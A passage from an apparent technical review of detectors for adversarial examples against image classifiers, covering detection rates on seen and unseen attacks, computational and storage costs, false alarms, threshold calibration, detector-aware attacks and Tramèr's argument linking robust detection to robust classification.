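|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.8% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| FGSM | 98.0% | 73.8% | 60.9% |
| Patch | 98.0% | 86.4% | 67.8% |
| Spatial distortion | 96.8% | 78.1% | 74.4% |
| Frequency change | 95.1% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7% | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| Pixel flip | 97.0% | 51.7% | 51.4% |
| Semantic rotation | 95.9% | 50.3% | 52.7% |

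The two older detectors did no better than chance on the last four attacks. Semantic rotation is based on a 2018 method that shifts an image's colours, so these four attacks cover colour changes and blur, which both leave neighbouring pixels correlated.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Blurring an image or shifting its colours often leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, and feature squeezing isn't meant to flag an image that the classifier still gets right. The older detectors may also have been poorly configured, since another baseline in the same comparison, which is trained on many attacks, scored about 50% even on FGSM and PGD. The Mahalanobis detector did catch most patches and spatial distortions, so attacks that don't resemble noise vary a lot in how hard they are to detect.

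Detectors can easily recognise adversarial patches they were trained on. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted ten different patches onto photographs from ImageNet and COCO, another large image collection. They then trained simple classifiers on features from a pretrained network to recognise patched images. When trained and tested on the same patch, classifiers using VGG16 features averaged 99.3% accuracy on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet.

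They then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. The best combination, which used features from a vision transformer, averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. The classifiers that had been nearly perfect on known patches lost the most accuracy. Results also depended heavily on the training patch. With VGG16 features on ImageNet, a detector trained on one patch was 57% accurate on the others, while one trained on a different patch was 74% accurate.

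Although these patches leave clearly visible traces, the detectors lost about 20 points on designs that weren't in their training data. A large perturbation therefore helps a trained detector only if the training data contained something similar.

### Detectors that try to avoid the problem

One remedy is to fit the detector without attack data. RLT and BEYOND are fitted only on ordinary images, so they necessarily score the same on "seen" and "unseen" attacks. Such a detector can still perform poorly. In the comparison by Yun and colleagues, DkNN also has identical scores for seen and unseen attacks, yet it was close to guessing on PGD on CIFAR-10. A detector fitted on ordinary images also tends to flag images unlike those it was fitted on, as RLT did with pixelated photographs.

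Another remedy is to train the detector on artificial perturbations. AdvCheck uses images with random noise in place of real attacks. *Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) imitates real attacks more closely. According to Yang and colleagues, it models the distribution of noise from gradient attacks and trains on pseudo-adversarial images made from that model. The detector can then learn a wider range of perturbations than a single attack would supply. How much this helps depends on how wide the range is, because attacks whose perturbations are unlike the artificial ones remain unseen in training.

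The graph-based detector in *NeuroTrace* is trained on real attacks, but it looks for their traces in the network's computation rather than in the pixels. In the paper's strictest test, the detector was trained on attacks that use the network's gradients (FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD from AutoAttack) and tested on three that don't, including Square. Its accuracy was 98.3% on each. With the two groups swapped, accuracy was 96.7% on PGD and 100% on FGSM and the PGD variant.

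The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 60 graphs per attack, 30 of them adversarial. A detector that catches all 30 could still miss up to about one in ten adversarial graphs in general. Oddly, the detector trained without FGSM scored 100% on FGSM, while a detector trained on FGSM scored 96.75% on a larger test set, which suggests that the small test set was easier. The budgets again went up to 0.3, so the experiment is good evidence of transfer between attack families at large budgets, but it doesn't cover small budgets, patches or colour changes.

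Kaul and colleagues' detector compares two descriptions of an image, its activations in a convolutional network and a copy with every pixel value rounded to a prime number. With two decimal places, a value of 0.38 is treated as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit for that pixel decides whether it becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector finds the image's neighbours among ordinary images in both descriptions and measures how differently the two sets are arranged. An SVM classifies the image from six such measurements.

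The idea is that an attack moves the activations into another class while the rounded image stays near its old neighbours. The primes probably contribute little. In their discussion of CIFAR-10, Kaul and colleagues use four decimal places, and the largest gap between primes below 10,000 is 36. Rounding therefore moves a pixel by less than 0.0036, which is smaller than one brightness step (1/255, or 0.0039). The rounded copy is practically the original image, so the detector mostly compares the network's activations for an image with its raw pixels.

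The proof in the title guarantees a gap between ordinary and adversarial images under several assumptions. The guaranteed gap grows with the square of the perturbation size, minus a term that depends on how spread out the ordinary neighbours are, so the guarantee is empty for small enough perturbations. In the tests, the detector does worst on blur, at 85.7%, because blur distorts both descriptions in similar ways.

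The other results are above 95% on 12 of 13 attacks, including the colour and frequency changes that defeated older detectors. But an SVM must be trained on adversarial examples, and the main description of the experiments does not specify which attacks produced them. If each test attack also appeared in training, these are results on seen attacks, and LNG's fall from 91% to 63% shows that such results can be a poor guide to performance on unseen ones.

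Krakover and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained to place images and matching captions close together in one space. Their detector measures how close an image lies to ten captions, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with unnatural texture". It combines the ten similarities into one score, with weights chosen so that the score varies most across 200 ordinary images. Choosing these weights requires neither the attacked classifier nor any adversarial examples.

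The distance between the groups of ordinary and attacked images in CLIP's space grew steadily with the budget, so larger perturbations again stand out more. At 8/255, the AUC across four classifiers was 94% to 99.6% on FGSM, 95% to 99.7% on PGD and 94% to 98% on Square. It was only 63% to 86% on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, though still much better than the wavelet estimate. Most of the captions describe noise or pixel tampering, so detection might well be even worse on an attack that changes colours smoothly.

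Attack data did influence the design. Krakover and colleagues used a validation set that included attacked images to compare four ways of combining the similarities, although the best three differed by less than 1.5 points on average. The wording of the captions mattered much more. "An image with noise" separated ordinary from attacked images for most attacks, while "A noisy image" did so for none. The researchers chose the final ten captions by hand, based on how well each did on the validation set.

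## What each kind of detector costs

Training on more attacks can help a detector catch unseen ones, but the defender has to generate those attacks first. The defender also has to fit the detector, score every input, store whatever the detector compares inputs with, and handle false alarms. A detector that requires little for one of these tasks often requires a lot for another.

### Computing a score

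Chen and colleagues criticize model-based detectors for their heavy computation. They timed six detectors on a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10, using a server with one RTX 3090 graphics card, and gave each a complexity formula, which shows how computation grows but leaves out constant factors. In the formulas, $m$ is the number of inputs, $l$ the number of layers (64 in this network), $n$ the number of neurons (50,782) and $t$ the number of training images (50,000). The last column is for images processed one at a time.

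| Detector | Formula | Seconds per image | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANR | $O(m)$ | 0.05 | 8 minutes |
| AdvCheck | $O(m)$ | 0.35 | 58 minutes |
| LID | $O(m \times l)$ | 1.35 | 3.8 hours |
| NIC | $O(m \times n)$ | 102.09 | 12 days |
| ML-LOO | $O(m \times l)$ | 225.40 | 26 days |
| NNIF | $O(m \times t \times l)$ | 695.08 | 80 days |

Chen and colleagues classify the two slowest detectors, NNIF and ML-LOO, as feature-based, so these timings don't show that model-based detectors are slower. NNIF would still be the slowest if ML-LOO were counted as model-based. AdvCheck, which is model-based, is faster than LID.

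The formulas are a poor guide to the running times. ML-LOO took 167 times as long as LID, although the two share a formula and Chen and colleagues used only three layers for ML-LOO. ML-LOO is slow mainly because it runs the classifier once for each value in the image, at about 0.07 seconds per run on CIFAR-10. A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many values, so scoring it would take about three hours even if each run took no longer. A graphics card can process many altered copies of an image at once, but the 0.07 seconds per run suggests that this test did not use that ability.

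NNIF is slow because it estimates how much each training image influenced the answer, which involves the gradient of the loss with respect to all the classifier's weights. This VGG19 has 39 million weights. Storing one gradient for each of the 50,000 training images would save time later but take about 7.8 terabytes at four bytes per number.

The figure for NIC is the least certain, because Chen and colleagues wrote their own implementation of it. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, the original NIC paper reported that the detector added at most 28% to the running time of a ResNet50. ANR's 0.05 seconds covers two runs of VGG19, so one run takes at most 0.025 seconds, and 28% of that is 0.007 seconds. Chen and colleagues' implementation took more than 10,000 times as long as that. The networks differ, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from the implementation.

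Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that AdvCheck takes on average 1/500 as much time as its competitors. The other five detectors took 205 seconds on average, 585 times as long as AdvCheck, but three slow detectors account for nearly all of that time. AdvCheck was about four times as fast as LID but took about seven times as long as ANR.

For many other detectors, the main cost is the number of times they run the classifier. If a detector uses $c$ altered copies, mutated models or attack steps per input, its cost is $O(m \times c)$:

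- Feature squeezing with three squeezers needs four runs, one for the original and one for each squeezed copy. The detector with 45 image transformations needs 46.
- Mutation testing needs about 230 runs for an input whose label never flips, far more than for a typical adversarial example. At 0.025 seconds per run, that takes almost 6 seconds. Nearly all inputs to a real service are ordinary, so the slow case is the usual one.
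- Detectors that attack the input again need a forward and a backward pass for each step. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel.
- FeatureLens never runs the classifier, because it works from image statistics alone.

A detector can add computation without adding delay. In their 2021 review, Aldahdooh and colleagues point out that detectors such as DNR and SFAD consist of several extra classifiers but add no delay, because they read the main classifier's layers while it runs. MagNet adds delay because it must check the image before the main classifier labels it.

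### Storage

Yun and colleagues compared four methods on a ResNet-110 with 1.73 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. One, by Mao and colleagues (2021), uses a separate pre-trained network to try to remove the perturbation.

| Detector | Billions of operations | Added parameters | Added parameters relative to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNG | 0.286 | 8.33 million | 4.81 times |
| RLT | 0.491 | 2.59 million | 1.49 times |
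| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 million | 11.91 times |
| Mao and colleagues | 5.25 | 38.12 million | 22.02 times |

RLT adds the fewest parameters, but LNG needs the fewest operations. Detectors like LNG, which look up stored examples, mostly need memory. Comparing an input with 5,000 stored lists of 1,024 activations takes only about 5 million multiplications.

A detector's memory use depends on what it stores. Yun and colleagues calculate that 40,000 reference images with 1,024 activations each come to 41 million numbers, or 24 times the parameter count of ResNet-110. For detectors that connect the reference images in a graph, they add a table with one entry for every pair of images, which brings the total to 1.64 billion numbers, or 948 times ResNet-110's parameter count. They call this a minimum, but it is too high for LNG, which builds a small graph for each input from the few nearest points.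 By the same calculation, a graph detector with 5,000 reference images would need at least 30 million numbers, yet they list LNG at 8.33 million in their own comparison.

DkNN more clearly needs a lot of storage. It can keep 1.2 billion numbers for a single layer, which take up about 4.8 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis detector needs fewer than 5,000 numbers for a layer with 64 channels and ten classes.

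The relative figures for BEYOND make it look worse than it would be on a large classifier, because it relies on a separate encoder whose size doesn't depend on the classifier it protects. One common encoder, BYOL, has 25.6 million parameters. That is 31 times as many as the smallest network Yun and colleagues list (a MobileNet with 0.8 million), but only 18% as many as the VGG19 that Chen and colleagues used for ImageNet (140 million).

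RLT's recovery networks can be made narrower or shallower to reduce its size, but this hurts detection more when the classifier is small. On ResNet-110 with CIFAR-100 images, cutting the added parameters from 2.98 times the classifier's to 0.04 times lowered the AUC on PGD examples only from 99.8% to 99.6%. On the smaller MobileNet, a cut from 1.89 times to 0.07 times lowered it from 97.4% to 87.7%.

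Yun and colleagues also fitted RLT to a much larger network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million parameters. The detector used 80 recovery networks and added about 29 million parameters, 0.337 times the classifier's own. That is a smaller share than it added to ResNet-110, but 11 times as many parameters. Detection was also worse, with an AUC on PGD examples of 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 99.5% for ResNet-110 in a similar test on CIFAR-10.

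FeatureLens is one of the smaller detectors. Yang and colleagues report that its classifiers have 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, compared with about a million for earlier deep detectors. These counts don't include the reference set of ordinary images.

### Fitting the detector and collecting attack data

Comparison detectors are the easiest to fit. Feature squeezing only needs a threshold, which takes one pass over some ordinary images to set, while MagNet also has to train its autoencoders. AdvCheck trains its small network on 210 to 310 images for 7 to 15 rounds. RLT trains its recovery networks and transformations for 50 rounds. In one experiment, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 ordinary images for this training, another 5,000 to convert the scores to percentiles, and 5,000 more to set the threshold.

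NIC takes much more work to train because it fits two classifiers per layer and one more to combine them, or 129 for a network with 64 layers. Because of NIC's complexity, Aldahdooh and colleagues didn't tune these classifiers or test NIC against attacks built on a substitute network. Yun and colleagues lacked the memory and computing power to run the older detectors against AutoAttack on ImageNet. Detectors that need more computation therefore tend to be tested less, especially on large images.

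The time needed to generate attack data depends mostly on the attack. At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured in 2017, making the 1,000 adversarial images that ML-LOO trains on would take 20 seconds with FGSM, 2.9 hours with the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner or 4.2 days with the L0 version. Attacking 45,000 images, as Metzen and colleagues did for their detector, would take 15 minutes with FGSM and more than five days with the L2 attack. Newer hardware is faster, but a long search like Carlini–Wagner still takes far longer than a one-step attack like FGSM.

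A defender who wants to cover several attacks or budgets has to repeat this work for each one. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a separate LID detector for every attack and budget they tested, which a real defender could not do without knowing which attack was coming.

Each time the owner retrains the classifier, its activations change, so the defender has to refit LID, the Mahalanobis detector, NIC, AdvCheck and RLT. For LID and the Mahalanobis detector, that includes making new adversarial examples. Feature squeezing needs only a new threshold. FeatureLens doesn't use the classifier and can stay as it is, as long as the attacks it was trained on still resemble those that fool the new classifier.

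### False alarms

At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector flags 50,000 of every million ordinary inputs. Checking each one for a minute would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The rates that Chen and colleagues measured on the CIFAR-10 VGG19 classifier differ far more than that round figure suggests:

| Detector | Ordinary images flagged | Flags per million |
|---|---|---|
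| AdvCheck | 0% | 0 |
| NNIF | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| NIC | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| ANR | 7.8% | 78,200 |
| ML-LOO | 13.7% | 136,800 |
| LID | 27.4% | 273,500 |

NNIF, the slowest detector, raises few false alarms, while ANR, the fastest, raises almost eight times as many. AdvCheck's measured false alarm rate of zero is imprecise. Chen and colleagues mention 2,000 ordinary images for a related test. If they used the same number here, a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million ordinary images, could still have produced none in the test.

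False alarms also determine whether a detector is worth having at all. Yun and colleagues measure the combined accuracy of the ResNet-110 classifier and RLT. An ordinary image counts as handled correctly if the classifier gets it right and RLT doesn't flag it. An attacked image counts if the classifier gets it right or RLT flags it. Against FGSM at 8/255, the results were:

| System | Ordinary images handled correctly | Attacked images handled correctly |
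|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 92.5% | 25.8% |
| With RLT, 1% false positives | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| With RLT, 5% false positives | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| With RLT, 10% false positives | 84.6% | 97.3% |

If attacks are rare, the loss on ordinary images outweighs the gain on attacked ones. By these figures, RLT at a 1% false-positive rate improves overall accuracy only if more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. At a 5% false-positive rate, more than about 5.7% must be attacks.

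This calculation treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm, the break-even point at the 1% setting falls to about one attack in 6,000 inputs. An operator therefore needs some estimate of how common attacks are and how much harm they do before choosing a threshold.

### Resetting the threshold when the inputs change

Yun and colleagues set RLT's threshold with a simple counting rule. They score $n$ ordinary images that played no part in fitting the detector, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position

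$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate they want and the brackets mean rounding up. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, $k$ is 4,751. If a new ordinary image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 5,001 positions in the combined list. The detector flags it only if it lands in one of the top 250, and 250/5,001 is just under 5%.

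Low false-positive rates require many calibration images. A target of 5% requires at least 19, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer images, the rule sets no finite threshold, so the detector flags nothing. Small sets also make the actual rate unpredictable. When Yun and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 calibration images for a 5% target, the actual rate had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and exceeded 8.3% in about one draw in twenty. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation was 0.25 points.

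The rule fails when new images come from a different source, because the threshold is a position among the old scores. A new camera or stronger compression can raise the scores of perfectly ordinary images. Yun and colleagues altered ordinary images in five ways and compared the false-positive rate at the old threshold with the rate after recalibrating on images altered in the same way:

| Change to ordinary images | Old threshold | Recalibrated threshold |
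|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

The old threshold would flag 788,000 of a million pixelated images. In a separate test, random noise of up to 8/255 left the flag rate at about 4.5%, while noise of up to 32/255 raised it to 17.5%.

Recalibration lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, which can let more attacks through. The results for the five changes cover only ordinary images, so they don't show how many attacks the recalibrated detector still catches. An experiment by Yun and colleagues suggests that the loss can be noticeable. They used a score similar to RLT's that also requires the unaltered original, and averaged the results over 12 combinations of dataset and network. When they calibrated it only on cropped images, it detected 96.1%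 of attacks but flagged 26.6% of mirrored images and 22.3% of noisy ones. Calibrating it on all three kinds together lowered those rates to 4.3% and 4.8% and raised the rate for cropped images slightly, from 5.0% to 5.6%, but the detection rate fell to 88.4%.

The operator also needs new calibration images known to be clean. If they come straight from live traffic, any attacks among them raise the threshold, and someone who can submit many inputs could raise it on purpose.

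## Attackers who know the detector

Only an attacker who knows about a detector can raise its threshold on purpose. Nearly all the detection rates so far are for attackers who did not know about the detector.

Researchers test detectors under two conditions. An unaware attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, but nothing about the detector. A detector-aware attacker knows both and looks for an input that fools the classifier and also passes the detector. Yun and colleagues call these two conditions limited and perfect knowledge. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) calls the unaware attacker a zero-knowledge adversary and uses "limited knowledge" for a case in between, where the attacker knows the detector's type and training method but not its weights.

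A detector's success against attackers who are unaware of it is weak evidence that it will stop attackers who know about it. Suppose 10,000 different perturbations within the budget would fool the classifier on some photograph, and the detector flags 9,900 of them. An unaware attacker uses whichever one their method finds, and the detector catches it about 99% of the time. A detector-aware attacker needs only one of the other 100. Security depends on whether undetected perturbations exist and how hard they are to find, which the detection rate against a particular attack method doesn't measure.

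A larger perturbation budget never hurts a perfect attacker who knows the detector, because every perturbation within a budget of 4/255 is also within a budget of 8/255. An attacker who doesn't know the detector can become easier to detect with a larger budget, as LID's rising detection rate against PGD showed.

Assuming that the attacker knows the detector is a strong assumption. Metzen and colleagues note that an operator often has to show users the classifier's answer but can keep the detector's output internal. But secrecy is weak protection, because Carlini and Wagner report also breaking detectors when the attacker knows the detection method but not the trained detector's parameters.

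### The first detectors to face such attacks

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues attacked their own detector, the small network attached to a middle layer, changing each pixel by at most one brightness step out of 255. The attack tried to fool both the classifier and the detector. For some ways of balancing these two goals, detection accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier got fewer than 30% of the images right. They then retrained the detector on attacks that kept adapting to it, and its accuracy stayed above 70% however the attacker balanced the goals.

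That is a real improvement, but at 70% accuracy the retrained detector still misses many attacks or raises many false alarms. It was also tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. When the attacker knew about the detector, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

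One of the ten detectors adds an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier and retrains it. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded on every image, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%. On CIFAR-10, the increase was under 5%.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious attack on a detector often made it look much stronger than it was. A single detector-aware attack may therefore fail because it is poorly designed, even when the detector is weak.

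An attacker who knows the defense can sometimes get past several weak detectors at once. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's answers on an image and on simplified copies. They sampled 100 images from each dataset, attacked those that the classifier got right, and succeeded on all of them. The table gives the average L2 change they needed.

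| What the attack had to get past | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Classifier on images with fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on images after 2 × 2 median smoothing | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Detector that uses both squeezers | 4.76 | 0.60 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks needed smaller changes to beat both squeezers than to beat colour reduction alone. An example that gets past the combined detector should nearly always survive colour reduction too, so the 0.95 for colour reduction alone probably reflects a weaker attack rather than a stronger defence. The adversarial examples also scored lower on average than ordinary images (0.168 against 0.225), so no threshold would have separated them well.

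Digits are a partial exception. An L2 change of 4.76 on a 784-pixel image is equivalent to shifting every pixel by 17% of the full range, although He et al. call the changes very small. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.60 is equivalent to a shift of about 1%, or 3 steps out of 255.

Warren He and colleagues then combined three detectors not designed to work together: Metzen and colleagues' network, a similar network that takes the image itself as input, and a test of how densely ordinary images surround an input's activations. Evading all three on CIFAR-10 raised the average L2 change from 0.11 to 0.18, about a tenth of the L2 change that the standard budget of 8/255 allows.

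Examples built to evade one detector often evade others. Of the examples built to pass Metzen and colleagues' detector, 92% also passed the density test and 51% passed the other network, but only about a fifth of the examples built to pass the density test passed either network.

### RLT and BEYOND at two budgets

Yun and colleagues compared newer detectors on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, using a published attack that takes full account of each detector. RLT checks the attacked network's layers for inconsistencies, BEYOND compares altered copies of an image in a separate encoder, and DLA (dense-layer analysis) examines activations in the network's fully connected layers. The researchers started from images that the classifier gets right and counted an image as handled safely unless the attack both changed the classifier's answer and passed the detector.

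| Detector | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 13.80% | 98.81% | 48.20% |
| RLT | 75.40% | 33.70% | 99.58% | 80.77% |
| DLA | 62.60% | 0.00% | 83.70% | 28.20% |

The larger perturbation budget (8/255) is only about three times the smaller one (2.55/255). At a 5% false positive rate, three other detectors in the comparison handled at most 7% of images safely at the smaller budget and none at the larger.

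Larger budgets therefore weaken model-based detectors too. RLT and BEYOND, which score how a model responds, both lost more than half of their protection at a 5% false positive rate. Against unaware attackers, RLT's AUC had generally risen with the budget, because those attackers use the extra budget to make the wrong answer more confident, which leaves bigger traces. A detector-aware attacker can use it to hide the traces instead.

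At a 5% false positive rate, BEYOND does better than RLT at a perturbation budget of 0.01 but much worse at 8/255. At a 50% false positive rate, RLT does better at both budgets.

RLT benefits from combining its two scores. At 8/255 and 5% false positives, each score alone kept about 17% of images safe, half as many as the two together. This is a larger gain than He and colleagues found, perhaps because the two scores measure different things. Evading RLT also conflicts with fooling the classifier. On 1,000 successful PGD examples, Yun and colleagues found that changes that would strengthen the wrong answer and changes that would lower one of RLT's scores pointed in opposing directions 99.8% of the time.

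They also ran a stronger attack that optimizes jointly for a wrong answer and a low RLT score. RLT alone then kept only 20.7% to 23.4% of images safe at a perturbation size of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, depending on how much weight the attack gave to evasion. At a 25% false positive rate, it kept 44% to 54% safe, compared with 19% for BEYOND.

Any such figure is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it. At 50% false positives, the safe share fell from 74.8% to 73.0% as the attack put more weight on evasion, and then to 68.5% at the highest weight tested. AdvCheck's own detector-aware test is limited in the same way. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on RLT have not yet been tried.

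In their paper, RLT kept 97.6% of images safe against an attack that queries the classifier up to 1,000 times, but that attack doesn't use the detector's score, so the result doesn't measure robustness to attackers who know the detector.

### Pairing a detector with an adversarially trained classifier

In adversarial training, a classifier learns to correctly label adversarial examples generated throughout training. When Yun and colleagues paired RLT with such a classifier and repeated the joint attack, the share of images handled safely rose from 21–23% to 93.3–93.6%.

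The classifier's more direct contribution is that it often still gives the right answer, in which case the attack has failed and the detector has nothing to catch. In another test, an adversarially trained classifier alone was right on 55.9% of attacked images, and adding RLT raised the share classified correctly or detected to 83.1%. Out of 100 attacked images, the classifier got about 56 right, the detector caught about 27 of the other 44, and about 17 got through.

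The classifier also gives the attacker fewer ways to evade detection, because it more tightly limits how far a wrong class can lead within the budget. The detector by Zhang and colleagues relies on this limit. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 10 points, and the budget lets an attacker shift the difference by at most 40. The attacker can make "dog" lead by anything up to 30 and can choose the version that the detector is least likely to flag. If "cat" leads by 5 and the attacker can shift the difference by only 7, "dog" can lead by at most 2. Few successful perturbations remain, and they all leave the input close to the decision boundary.

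Most of the 93% probably comes from the classifier. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 50%, so that the detector rejected half of all ordinary images, added only 3 to 4 points. BEYOND's reported result with an adversarially trained classifier, at 25% false positives, is 93.2%, compared with 94.0% to 95.4% for RLT. Without adversarial training, RLT led by at least 25 points.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary images, and the 93% doesn't reflect this because it counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack. If the classifier gets 85% of ordinary images right, for example, 93.4% of those is 79% of all images. With three other adversarially trained classifiers, the safe share was lower, at 75% to 83%.

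### Detectors attacked directly in 2026

In the most direct recent test, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) attacked five detectors, each with an attack aimed at that detector's score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it to recover the true label on examples built to fool both networks. The detector flags an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the class the classifier chose.

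The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that passed each detector, at a false positive rate of about 5%. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Detector | Attack budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 8/255 | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 8/255 | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
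| Logistic regression on activations | 8/255 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier | 3.0 in L2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Detectors based on confidence or on the position of activations offered almost no protection. The verifier did much better but still missed more than half of the attacks at 8/255.

The verifier trained only on PGD examples. It did almost equally well against two other attacks with the same L-infinity budget, one of them based on AutoAttack. Against the L2 attack, it failed almost completely on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and coped only on STL-10. Perturbation size may explain part of this. On a 32 × 32 image, the L2 budget of 3.0 is about 1.7 times the largest L2 norm possible under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. STL-10 images are 96 × 96, and if the test used them at that size, the largest possible norm is 5.2, so the L2 attack was relatively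 small.

Nearly all of the verifier's protection came from training against detector-aware attacks. Without that training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, far worse than guessing, and 99.8% of the attacks got past it.

A verifier trained this way is really a second, adversarially trained classifier. As is usual with adversarial training, it is less accurate on ordinary images, getting 85.7% of CIFAR-10 right while the original classifier got 93.4%. Its result and RLT's both suggest that whatever protection exists against detector-aware attackers comes mostly from adversarial training.

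### A robust detector would yield a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason why detection has been so difficult. The argument concerns classifiers that can also reject an input. Such a classifier is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

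Tramèr turns any such system into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at half the distance. Suppose an attacker gives this classifier an altered image $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of the original $x$.

1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it doesn't reject the image, return its label. The label must be correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image, $x'$.
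3. The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it.
4. The label is correct even if the search finds some other image, because

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon ,$$

and the system never gives an accepted image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ a wrong label.

With $\epsilon$ = 8/255, the attacker can move each pixel by up to 4 steps of 1/255 and the search can move it by up to 4 more, so no pixel in the image the search finds is more than 8 steps from its original value. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one by choosing the valid message nearest to the one received.

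Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for perturbations up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If an attacked image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ passes this test, every image within $\epsilon/2$ of it has the same label. One of those images lies halfway to $x$, where the robust classifier gives the correct label, so the attacked image's label is correct too. The detector also rejects every ordinary image on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on ordinary images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

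The main limit is the search in step 2. Nobody knows how to search all the images within a given distance in a reasonable time for a deep network, so the construction is not a practical classifier. A good detector could therefore exist even if no fast, equally robust classifier does.

Tramèr thinks this is an unlikely way out, because robust classifiers appear to be limited by training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The evidence for this data limit is suggestive but not conclusive. The proof also requires a true distance metric, so it doesn't cover adversarial patches, whose size researchers usually measure by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover.

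Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the argument closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. With current methods, then, the option to reject inputs seems to roughly double the perturbation size a defence can withstand at a similar level of robustness.

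A claim of strong detection is therefore also a claim about classification, and researchers understand the limits of robust classifiers much better. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into the share of images on which each system would be robust, by subtracting the classifier's error rate, the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known at the time, usually by a wide margin. Several are detectors from earlier sections:

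| Detector | Dataset | Detection budget | Implied robust share at half the budget | Best classifier in 2021 at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 in L2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 in L2 | at least 67% | 54% |

The list includes distance, comparison and model-based detectors, so the problem isn't specific to one kind. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. The results can be accurate for attackers who don't know about the detector, and are implausible only as claims about attackers who do.

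Testing against a detector-aware attacker doesn't guarantee a plausible result either. One 2021 detector missed at most 5% of such attacks on digits with an L2 budget of 8.9, at a false-positive rate of up to 20%. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one for the other, and the test attack must have been far from the best possible.

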